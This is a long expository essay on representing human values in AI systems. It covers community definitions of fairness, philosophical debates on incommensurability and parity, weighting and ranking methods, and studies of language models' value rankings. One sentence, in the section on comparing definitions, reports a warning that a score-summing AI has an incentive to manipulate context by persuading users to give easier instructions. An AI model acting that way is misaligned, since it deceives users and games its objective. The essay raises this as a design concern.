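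In 2025 Edelman and colleagues proposed a wider research programme on what they call thick models of value. These models would restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not what people say. For example, a model might require that a value be part of living well, or that a norm come from a community's actual practice. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The programme, the moral graph and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

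### Comparing definitions and extending them to new cases

A critic could object that if every community defines fairness for itself, nobody can compare the results or apply them to new cases. For example, uHelp's operators couldn't use the scores to tell which of their communities is fairer, because one score measures give and take and the other measures workload. The scoring formula makes comparison even harder because it divides by the number of properties, not by their total importance. With irrelevant properties left out, a perfect record would earn the older people's community 0.9, but the single parents only 0.75.

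The operators can avoid part of this problem by testing both communities against the same properties, which Osman and d'Inverno allow. Suppose ten volunteers each do five tasks for thirty older people who never volunteer. The workload is even, so the group fully satisfies *p*₃, but all thirty older members violate *p*₁. Reporting both results makes the comparison clearer than a single fairness score would.

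A common score may also be undesirable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up its scores across contexts has an incentive to manipulate the context, for instance by persuading users to give it easier instructions. They propose systems that rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but have no preference between different sequences. They admit it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

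Extending definitions to new cases is harder. A new community can borrow properties from the general taxonomy, but the taxonomy doesn't record why anybody adopted them. The single parents wanted balanced give and take to stop greedy members. If the program had this reason, it might infer that the rule serves no purpose among older people who need help and aren't greedy. Edelman and colleagues want models to include such justifications to guide decisions in unfamiliar situations. Recording the reasons could also help with Tzeng and Dignum's worry that a concrete definition may become outdated, since it would show when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

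The taxonomy also places no limit on what a community can call fair. A group could define fairness as giving its founders priority for every volunteer's help, and would then get a perfect fairness score for doing so. Edelman and colleagues discuss a kind of restriction that might exclude this definition, which is that people must be able to justify a norm to one another. But a modeller who imposes it makes part of the decision that Osman and d'Inverno wanted to leave to the community.

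## Whether conflicting values can be weighed on one scale

A group that has agreed what privacy and fairness mean can still face options that improve one but worsen the other. A weighted sum settles such a choice by assuming a rate at which gains in one value make up for losses in the other. Many philosophers doubt that such a rate always exists.

People who doubt that conflicting values can be weighed on one scale often call them incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for things without a common measure. The Pythagoreans noticed that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1, but the diagonal is √2, so both lengths have a place on the scale of real numbers. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the term for values that share no unit. Such values can't be added together, but they may still be ranked. The greater worry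 is that two options may be incommensurable in a stronger sense, in which neither is better and they are not equally good, so even a ranking would have a gap.

### Situational and inherent conflict

Two values can conflict even if they can be weighed on one scale, so conflict needs its own definition. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines two values as conflicting, for an action in a given state of the world, if the action promotes one and demotes the other. The values conform if the action promotes both or demotes both.

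Some values conflict only in certain situations. A shopper who values frugality and quality promotes frugality but demotes quality by buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it promotes both values. Two values conflict inherently if every action, in every state, either moves them in opposite directions or leaves both unchanged. Chhogyal and colleagues give the example of a free market and a regulated economy. Raising a tariff promotes regulation and demotes the free market, and they think every other action has a similar effect.

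A program can record an inherent conflict without mentioning any action, so it can check a list of values for consistency before anyone has to choose. The definition also implies that if two values both conflict inherently with a third, they always rise and fall together. Chhogyal and colleagues treat such a pair as one value, so each value has at most one inherent opposite.

Few real values meet this strict definition. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice", another of their examples, may not meet it, because paid parental leave could give pregnant women more choice and also make abortion less common. Whether a conflict counts as inherent also depends on which actions the modeller lists. If the team with the video link could only switch between a clear picture and no picture, privacy and awareness would count as inherently opposed. Adding the option to delete old recordings, which promotes privacy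 and doesn't affect awareness, would make the conflict situational.

Isaiah Berlin's claim that people cannot fully realise all fundamental values together holds even if those values conflict only in some situations. For example, justice may require punishing a criminal whom mercy would spare, but freeing an innocent prisoner serves both. Even two inherently conflicting values could share a scale, because they could trade off at a constant rate everywhere. We have to compare options to find out whether they do.

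### The small improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of Raz's argument, which for this example runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
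3. The legal career with slightly higher pay is not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If both careers had a utility of 6, a raise that lifted the legal career to 6.1 would put it ahead of the musical one. Therefore, no single utility function can satisfy all three premises. In 1958 Duncan Luce attributed an early version of the argument, which was about preferences, to Howard Raiffa, who later helped popularise the additive formula.

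A musical career and a legal career can be easy to compare even though they serve different values, since a superb musical career is clearly better than a miserable legal one. The comparison must also be made in a particular respect. The careers are easy to compare on pay, for example, and the difficulty arises only when the person choosing asks which is better overall.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. The dispute is about premises 1 and 3, because "neither seems better" doesn't imply "neither is better".

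### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the careers are incomparable. There are good reasons for each, neither set outweighs the other, and the person may choose either. Raz thinks some relationships even depend on incomparability. If a stranger offers people a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, they usually react with indignation. Raz explains this by arguing that only people who refuse to compare companionship with money are capable of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than the money, because that would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

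Chang objects that incomparability is symmetrical, whereas people treat friendship and money differently. They won't sell a friendship, at least below some very high price, but they would give up money for one if they could. This suggests that they do compare the two and value friendship far more.

A broader objection to incomparability is the chaining argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses it to defend a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable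 pair incomparable, as Chang assumes, then the second-last sculptor is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up the line to Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

This argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument illegitimately relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, identifies the most controversial step as the move from the last sculptor who is worse than Mozart to the first who is not. People who think that better, worse and equal are the only possible comparisons will say that comparability ends there. In *Parity and Comparability*, Henrik Andersson similarly worries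 that Chang may be assuming what the argument was meant to prove. This concern seems justified, because the assumption about small differences is plausible only to someone who already suspects there is a fourth relation.

Carlson also shows how to define parity using only the relation "better than". Roughly, the two careers are on a par if neither is better, but some raise would bring the legal career to a point where any further improvement would make it better than the musical one. They are incomparable if no change to either career leads to such a point. By this test, Raz's own example is probably a case of parity, since a large enough raise would presumably make the legal career better. A program that stores only a partial order could therefore tell parity from incomparability, provided the order covers enough variants of each option.

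### Vagueness

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that the careers seem incommensurable because "better than" is vague, like "red". A vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. The legal career is better under some sharpenings and the musical career under others, so neither is definitely better. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that Raz's argument can't rule out this explanation.

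Broome once went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle:

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

Suppose a musical career is definitely neither better than the legal one, nor worse, nor equal to it, and that it is then improved step by step until it is definitely better. Since "better" is vague, some of the improved careers will be borderline. The legal career is definitely not better than they are, but it is unclear whether they are better than the legal career. By the collapsing principle, they are definitely better, so they can't be borderline. Broome was sure that borderline cases exist, so he rejected the definite gap.

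Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* offers a counterexample to the principle. In one that Broome retells from Elson, a traveller prefers large countries to others and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, a contradiction.

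Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, although he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. The vagueness view can be defended without it, as Elson (2017) does in *Incommensurability as vagueness*. But without the principle, vagueness no longer excludes real gaps. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, gives a formal model that allows both.

The main objection to the vagueness view is that stipulation can settle vague cases but not hard choices. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, notes that if we decide to call a man with thinning hair bald, we have settled the matter. But people torn between investment banking and interior design can't settle which career is better by declaring that banking is. Chang finds the same difficulty when the stakes are low, as when a teacher judges two very different finger paintings. A defender could answer that stipulation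 never settles questions about value. Chang replies that vagueness would then not explain why such choices are hard. This reply is persuasive, since a machine that picked one precise meaning of "better career" at random would not have helped anyone choose.

### Full comparability

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that there are no gaps in comparability. Their evidence is how people reason with comparative words. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam, and the same pattern seems valid for "good" and "better".

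Suppose two musical careers differ only by $10 a year in pay. The better-paid one just counts as good, and the other just falls short. A legal career can't be incomparable with both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career, which isn't good. If the legal career isn't good, the better-paid musical career is better than it. The same reasoning applies at the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and so on, which leaves very little room for incomparability.

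*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) disputes these arguments. Chang also doubts that there is always a precise truth about whether one more dollar would make a banking career better than a design career. But full comparability doesn't require a precise truth. Dorr and colleagues claim that one career is better or the two are equal, and this is compatible with Broome's view that it is indeterminate which of these is true. The ignorance view adds that one of these comparisons definitely holds but people don't know which, so it needs more support than comparability does.

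The argument also applies only to ordinary comparatives. Logicians sometimes say that one theory is "at least as strong as" another when it entails the other, which leaves many pairs of theories unranked. Dorr and colleagues don't count this as a real comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from the ordinary meanings of "strong" and "as". "Better under every acceptable weighting" looks like another such technical relation. A program could therefore use it and leave some pairs of options unranked, even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better".

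### What each view requires of a model

| View | How the two careers compare | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No comparison holds | A partial order |
| Parity | They are on a par | A partial order that marks parity separately |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which comparison holds | A set of utility functions, one for each sharpening |
| Ignorance | One comparison holds, but nobody knows which | One utility function with uncertain weights |

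Partial orders and sets of utility functions are closely connected. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without completeness. If preferences between lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every *u* in 𝒰

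Option A is strictly better than option B if every function gives A at least as high a number as B and at least one gives it a higher number. If the functions disagree about which option is higher, the two options stay unranked.

For example, suppose a person gives pay a weight *w* somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and artistic freedom the rest. Each permitted weight gives one utility function. The totals change in a straight line as *w* changes, so it is enough to check both ends of the range (the scores are invented):

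| Career | Pay | Artistic freedom | Total if *w* = 0.4 | Total if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist | 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Lawyer | 7 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Lawyer, small raise | 7.5 | 4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Lawyer, large raise | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The functions rank the legal and musical careers differently. Every function scores the legal career higher with the small raise than without it, but at *w* = 0.4 it still scores lower than the musical one. This is the pattern in Raz's argument. With the large raise, the legal career scores higher than the musical one at every permitted weight.

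A program could instead treat the weight as unknown. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.5, and both original careers score 5.5. The small raise lifts the legal career to 5.75, so this program recommends it, while the program with a set of functions would leave the choice open. The philosophical disagreement therefore affects what advice the person gets.

Giving each option a range of scores is simpler, but it loses information. The legal career scores 5.2 to 5.8 without the small raise and 5.4 to 6.1 with it. These ranges overlap, so a program that requires one range to lie wholly above the other can't rank the career higher with the raise. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* also proves mathematically that such ranges can't represent parity.

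The multi-utility rule has a disputed consequence for risky choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss decides what each of two bets pays:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet X | Lawyer, small raise | Clarinettist, small raise |
| Bet Y | Clarinettist | Lawyer |

A person may think that neither of two careers is better than the other, even if one comes with a small raise. If bets X and Y each offer an even chance of either career, but X adds the raise, every utility function that fits the person's preferences favours X. Yet if the bets give different careers on each coin toss, the career from X is never better than the one from Y. Hare thinks that people should choose X anyway, but others disagree.

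### Permitted choices that end in a worse place

A natural rule allows people to choose either of two unranked options. Following it can leave them worse off, as in the money pump with the apple and the orange. For example, the person could turn down the legal career with the small raise to become a clarinettist, then later accept the same legal job without the raise.

Broome discusses the same problem using Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. He argues that if incommensurability is vagueness, one of the two choices was definitely wrong, even if it is indeterminate which. Similarly, in the career example, the legal career with the small raise is better than the musical one whenever *w* is above 4/9, and the musical career is better than the legal one without the raise whenever *w* is below 0.5. At least one of these conditions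 holds for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the person made a mistake whichever weight is used.

A program could use this result to avoid the loss. Choosing music over the better-paid legal career makes sense only if *w* is at most 4/9, so after choosing music the program could discard the higher weights and then reject the second legal job. Broome would not require this of a person, who may regret choosing music and accept a loss to reverse that choice.

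Chang denies that there was any mistake. In Chang's view, hard choices leave people free to change direction, even at a cost. People can also commit to music, which gives them a new reason to stay with it and may make the later switch wrong. This position is convincing for people who change their minds, but less so for software that chooses on someone's behalf, because the software could drift from one option to a worse one while its user's priorities stayed the same. Such software should probably keep to weights that fit its earlier choices until the user asks for something different.

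### Taboo trade-offs

These arguments rely on philosophers' intuitions about examples, but psychologists have tested how people react to such comparisons. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a boy who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the administrator could spend $1 million on the transplant or on other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it compares a life with money. In the other version, the administrator could save only one of two sick boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two lives. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose, and whether the decision was quick and easy or long and difficult.

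In the tragic version, participants thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time. In the taboo version, they thought worse of an administrator who did so, even one who decided to save the boy. They seem to have objected to the comparison itself as well as to the wrong result.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up something many of them held sacred. Adding material benefits to a deal increased violent opposition among people who held the issue sacred, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced it. A model in which money always adds utility would wrongly predict that the benefits reduce opposition. A modeller could still keep a utility function by counting the insult of being offered material benefits for something sacred as part of the outcome.

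Neither result shows that lives and money are incomparable. If they were, participants should have accepted either decision by the administrator, but they condemned choosing the money. This fits Chang's view that people rank such things far apart. People also accept less explicit trade-offs. Chang describes an emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, although working 20 hours would save more lives. Few people would blame the doctor. Modellers who ask people directly how much money a life is worth may therefore measure their indignation at the question instead of the trade-offs they accept.

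### A partly shared scale in language models

If values had fixed positions on one scale, a modeller who knew how honesty and privacy each compare with helpfulness could work out how honesty compares with privacy. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested a related idea on five fairly small open language models. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as asking for a glowing review of a cousin's café that the user had never visited. They told each model which value to put first, and a second language model scored how well each reply preserved each value.

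Che and Wu then used the models' internal activity to place the values on one shared axis. They used the distance between two values to predict which replies would break the priority rule, without any scored replies for the pair they were testing. Given one reply that broke the rule and one that kept it, the method identified the one that broke it between 69% and 81% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

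When the conflict involved helpfulness or autonomy, the predictions were nearly as good as those of a method trained on that pair of values. They were worse when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy. When Che and Wu used only ten pairs to place the values, they ordered privacy wrongly relative to both honesty and fairness. The shared axis seems to capture the contrast between doing what the user wants and holding back, but much less of how the reasons for holding back compare. Each prediction also depends on the model's internal activity for the particular request and reply, so the axis isn't a fixed ranking.

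### Evidence that would separate the views

Researchers could begin by repeating the small improvement test after people have learned more about both options, for example by trying both jobs. If the difficulty comes from ignorance, a small raise should settle the choice for people who know both jobs well. If it doesn't, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

Broome's view also predicts that as the musical career improves step by step, the case for calling it better should strengthen at each step. If there is a definite gap instead, improvements should make no difference to the comparison over some stretch. Researchers could look for such a stretch by asking people to rate the strength of their judgement at each step, although uncertainty could also make the ratings change gradually. To test Chang's objection, they could have an authority declare one career better and then ask people whether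 this settles the question. Large improvements would distinguish parity from incomparability in Carlson's sense, because they should eventually make one option better only if the two were on a par.

These experiments would show how people judge options, but philosophers could still say that the judgements are mistaken. Someone designing a machine doesn't need to settle that dispute, and only needs to know whether more information usually lets people rank the options. If it does, the machine should keep asking questions, and if it doesn't, the machine should show the person the remaining options and let them choose.

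## Whether ranking values settles what to choose

People who think their values share a scale may still be unable to say what the weights are. They find it easier to rank values, for example by saying that safety matters more than privacy. Software designers often only rank values too. Morgan and Wyner found that numerical weights appear only occasionally in programs that represent values.

A ranking of values is enough in Bench-Capon's argumentation frameworks, because each attack involves only two values and amounts don't matter. In most choices, amounts do matter. Suppose a factory must choose between two systems for monitoring its workers. System X prevents six accidents a year and leaves four hours of each ten-hour shift unrecorded. System Y prevents three accidents a year and leaves nine hours unrecorded. Everyone at the factory agrees that safety matters more than privacy, but they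 could still reasonably choose either system.

### Several values against one

In a simple model, an option either promotes a value or doesn't, with no differences in degree. A team ranks safety above privacy and privacy above comfort. One option promotes only safety, and another promotes both privacy and comfort. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the first option wins by 5 to 4. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, it loses by 5 to 7. Both sets of weights fit the ranking, so the ranking can't settle the choice.

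The ranking does settle many other comparisons, provided that adding the same value to both options never changes which is better. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed this rule in 1931 for comparing the probabilities of events. If the team accepts it, they can compare two options by going down the ranking from the top and counting how many values each has promoted so far. An option that never falls behind is at least as good as the other. In the example, one option is ahead after safety, the two are level after privacy, and the other is ahead after comfort, so the test gives no answer.

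With three values, this is the only open case among the 13 possible comparisons between sets that have no value in common. The share of open cases grows quickly with the number of values, to 26 of 121 with five values and 12,222 of 29,524 (about 41%) with the ten values in Schwartz's theory.

The team could fill these gaps by ranking whole sets of values directly. But then there may be no weights that fit the ranking, even if it obeys de Finetti's rule. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered this in 1959. As Conder and Slinko (2004) explain in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, weights always exist for up to four items, but not always for five. Their example, with values in place of numbered items, consists of four judgements:

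| Better | Worse |
|---|---|
| Safety, fairness | Privacy, comfort, speed |
| Privacy, comfort | Safety, speed |
| Privacy, speed | Fairness, comfort |
| Comfort, speed | Privacy |

If weights existed, the left column's total weight would have to be higher than the right column's. But each column contains safety and fairness once each, and privacy, comfort and speed twice each, so the totals are equal whatever the weights are.

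None of the four judgements looks odd by itself. If safety has a weight of 14, privacy 11, fairness 8, comfort 7 and speed 4, then each row of the table is a tie (22 to 22 in the first), and a team could reach all four judgements by breaking every tie in favour of the left side. Conder and Slinko call a ranking like this "almost representable", because the weights never contradict it but leave some pairs tied. An additive model would therefore do little harm here, since it would treat some close calls as ties and get everything else right.

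### Absolute priority

A team can make its ranking decisive by giving safety absolute priority and using privacy only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. This order selects system X, but it would rank a system that recorded workers for the whole shift above X if that system avoided an average of 6.01 accidents a year.

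The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation trumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Griffin also describes a weaker relation, discontinuity, which can hold once there is enough of the lower value. The factory might decide, for example, that when workers have at least four unrecorded hours, any gain in safety outranks further privacy. This rule would still favour X over Y, but it wouldn't commit the factory to recording the whole shift. Discontinuity is more plausible, but it needs a threshold, which a ranking doesn't supply.

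Absolute priority also requires a break between harms that are nearly alike. Suppose that preventing one death outweighs preventing any number of bruises, and arrange injuries from death to bruises in small steps of severity. *Millian Superiorities* proves that at some step, enough cases of the worse injury must outweigh any number of the slightly milder one. Otherwise some number of the second-worst injuries would be at least as bad as one death, some number of the third-worst would be at least as bad as those, and so on until some number of bruises was at least as bad as the death. This break is less sharp than other philosophers had suggested, since a single case of the worse injury need not outweigh any number of the milder one. The proof assumes that all amounts of these injuries can be compared, which people who think some harms are incomparable will reject.

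There is a mathematical difficulty too. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function with real numbers as its values can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous amounts. The continuity axiom already excluded strict hierarchies for lotteries, but Debreu's result holds without any risk. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were such a function. For each level of safety, take one option with no privacy and one with full privacy. The second must have a higher utility, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
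2. Any option with slightly more safety must lie above the whole gap. The gaps for different levels of safety therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own.
4. A continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

This matters less for a program, which can store only finitely many levels. If privacy and awareness both have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × privacy + awareness ranks options exactly as strict priority for privacy would. If privacy scores can have one decimal place, the multiplier must be above 100, and each further decimal place raises that threshold tenfold. A program can also compare the values one at a time, without a utility function. The stronger objection to absolute priority is that few people would put a whole workforce under constant recording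 to avoid a hundredth of an accident a year.

### How the scale changes the result

If the factory rejects absolute priority, it needs weights. Suppose it uses the additive model with weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for privacy, and each score runs from 0 to 1. Unrecorded hours can range from 0 to 10, so X gets 0.4 for privacy and Y gets 0.9. For safety, one engineer might set the top of the scale at ten accidents avoided, the number a perfect system would avoid. Another might set it at six, the most that any available system avoids.

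| Scale for accidents avoided | System X | System Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Y |
| 0 to 6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 | X |

On the longer scale, each avoided accident adds 0.06 to the total and each unrecorded hour adds 0.04, so avoiding one accident counts as much as 1.5 unrecorded hours. On the shorter scale, each avoided accident adds 0.1, which makes it worth 2.5 hours. X avoids three more accidents than Y but leaves five fewer hours unrecorded, so X should be chosen only if avoiding an accident is worth more than 5/3 hours. That holds on the shorter scale but not on the longer one, and the weight for safety is 0.6 on both, so the weight alone doesn't settle the choice.

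To keep the same exchange rate on the shorter scale, the factory has to reduce safety's weight in proportion, from 0.6 to 0.36. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.47 for safety and 0.53 for privacy, and Y wins again. Privacy now has the larger weight, although nobody at the factory thinks it matters more, because even the order of the weights depends on the scales.

The usual remedy is swing weighting. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, defines a swing weight as the importance of a value's change from worst to best, compared with the same change in the other values. One way to ask for these weights is:

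1. Tell people where each scale begins and ends.
2. Ask which change, from the bottom of its scale to the top, they would most like to have, and give it 100 points.
3. Ask how many points each of the other changes deserves in comparison.
4. Divide each number of points by the total.

At the factory, people might give 100 points to an increase from zero to ten unrecorded hours, and 90 points to an increase from zero to six avoided accidents. The weights are then 0.53 for privacy and 0.47 for safety, as in the corrected calculation.

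### Whether people adjust their weights

Swing weighting works only if people pay attention to the size of the change, and they often don't. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, notes that people readily say health matters more than money without asking how much health or how much money. In a study he describes, people would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. Keeney has called failing to adjust weights to ranges "the most common critical mistake".

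Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reported an early test in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. They told 34 students about three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and said that mileage was twice as important as the car's weight. In a second scenario, every car's mileage doubled. The best and worst cars still scored 100 and 0 for mileage, but the difference between them was now 40 miles per gallon instead of 20, so mileage should have become four times as important as the car's weight. Twenty-four students saw no need to change its importance, and only five gave the right answer.

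In a more realistic experiment, 20 other students weighted six features of apartments and six features of sites for a gas plant, then did so again after the researchers changed the range of one feature. Only 19 of the 40 adjustments went in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance.

In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared three ways of asking. One choice was between jobs with different salaries and numbers of vacation days. When Fischer doubled the range of vacation days, people who simply rated importance did not give vacation more weight. People who used swing weights did better, and so did those who made direct trade-offs, for example by lowering the top salary until the two ranges seemed equally important. Monat gives the results on a scale where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment:

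| Method | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Trade-offs aren't clearly the best method, because they also gave more weight to the most important feature than the other two methods did. Swing weighting may be biased too, because it starts from the most important value, whereas a method called SMART starts from the least important one. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, asked students to weight the features of different means of transport and found that the starting point influenced the weights.

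A partial adjustment can still lead to a bad choice. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching this $200 range over the whole scale makes the cheapest car win, although it is better than the others only on price. Fully adjusted weights favour the most expensive car by 8.2 to 1.8. With an adjustment of 0.62, the level Fischer's swing weighters reached, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

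Monat would let people keep their ordinary weights and fix the scales instead. Each scale would run from the worst to the best level that a person can imagine or has experienced, regardless of the options available. The factory would then keep its scale of 0 to 10 accidents even if no system on the market avoided more than six. This is attractive because people seem to think of importance as stable. But it assumes that the ends people name are the ones they had in mind when they chose the weights. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for other ranges.

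Even exchange rates that people state outright can depend on the setting. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay to save travel time when buying a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. They valued an hour at almost twice as many dollars when buying the television. They seem to have judged the money as a proportion of the price. A modeller should therefore ask about amounts close to those in the actual decision.

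### Rankings from forced choices

Researchers who study the values of language models mostly avoid asking a model how much weight it gives each value. Instead, they make it choose between two options many times and record which values it favours. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this method. Models struggle to use a rating scale consistently, and a choice between two options doesn't need one. Researchers can also present the options in both orders, to correct for a model that favours whichever comes first.

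A choice between two options can involve more than two values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes an example from DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Emma has to decide whether to tell people about her health. Telling them goes with honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and keeping quiet goes with self, independence and privacy. A model that advises Emma to tell them has preferred the first group of values to the second, but it may still rank privacy above honesty.

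A common way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Elo system from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and beating a strong opponent raises it more. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains how this works for 16 values in AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 dilemmas about AI. Each choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other one. The final ratings determine each value's rank from 1 to 16.

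The method is simple, but a value can rise in the ranking just because it often appears with another value. If love often appears beside honesty, and the model responds only to honesty, love will rise as well. Converting ratings to ranks also hides how far apart the values are.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by giving each option a single value. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They grouped these values into four broad ones. For each pair of broad values, they calculated how often a model chose one over the other, and then averaged each value's three results. Unlike a simple count of wins, this average doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up. All three models they tested preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection.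 But the method assumes that each option has one dominant value, which Emma's dilemma makes doubtful.

### How stable the rankings are

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested eight models on all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values. The scenarios came from seven professional domains and varied in severity and in how soon someone had to decide. A value's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model chose it. These are some of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5:

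| Value | All domains | Healthcare | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 92.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Security | 77.7% | 68.4% | 84.4% |
| Benevolence | 70.9% | 60.5% | 75.2% |
| Self-direction | 64.3% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| Hedonism | 28.2% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| Power | 5.3% | 2.5% | 11.9% |

Universalism stays at the top and power at the bottom, but the middle of the ranking changes between fields. Self-direction is fourth overall, second in healthcare and sixth in defence. Other models' rankings change more. Security is first in defence for six of the eight models, although it is first overall for only four of them.

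Such changes could occur even if a model's priorities are the same in every domain. Decisions about defence presumably put more security at stake than decisions about schools. A model with a constant exchange rate between security and self-direction could choose security more often when more of it is at risk, just as the factory's weights depended on how many accidents were in question. Win rates can't distinguish this from a change in priorities, because nobody measured how much of each value was at stake. Lee acknowledges that forced choices show the order of values but not the size of their weights.

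The details of a scenario also often change which option a model chooses. Lee had each model write five versions of every scenario and choose an option in each. All five choices agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time, so the models do have preferences. When Lee repeated identical questions three to four weeks later, 91.7% to 98.6% of the answers were the same, so testing only with repeated questions makes a ranking look more stable than it is. According to *GYROval* (2026), which compares several tests of this kind, the repeat test for DailyDilemmas covered only 100 dilemmas and one model.

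Lee also reports that at least three of the five versions agreed in every case, and takes this as evidence of a stable majority preference. It isn't, because five choices between two options always include at least three that match. Lee's explanation of the least consistent pairs is also doubtful. Lee describes one of these pairs, security and universalism, as neighbours on Schwartz's circle, but conformity, tradition and benevolence lie between them. A simpler explanation is that both are usually chosen over other values, so the choice between them is close and a small change in the story can reverse it.

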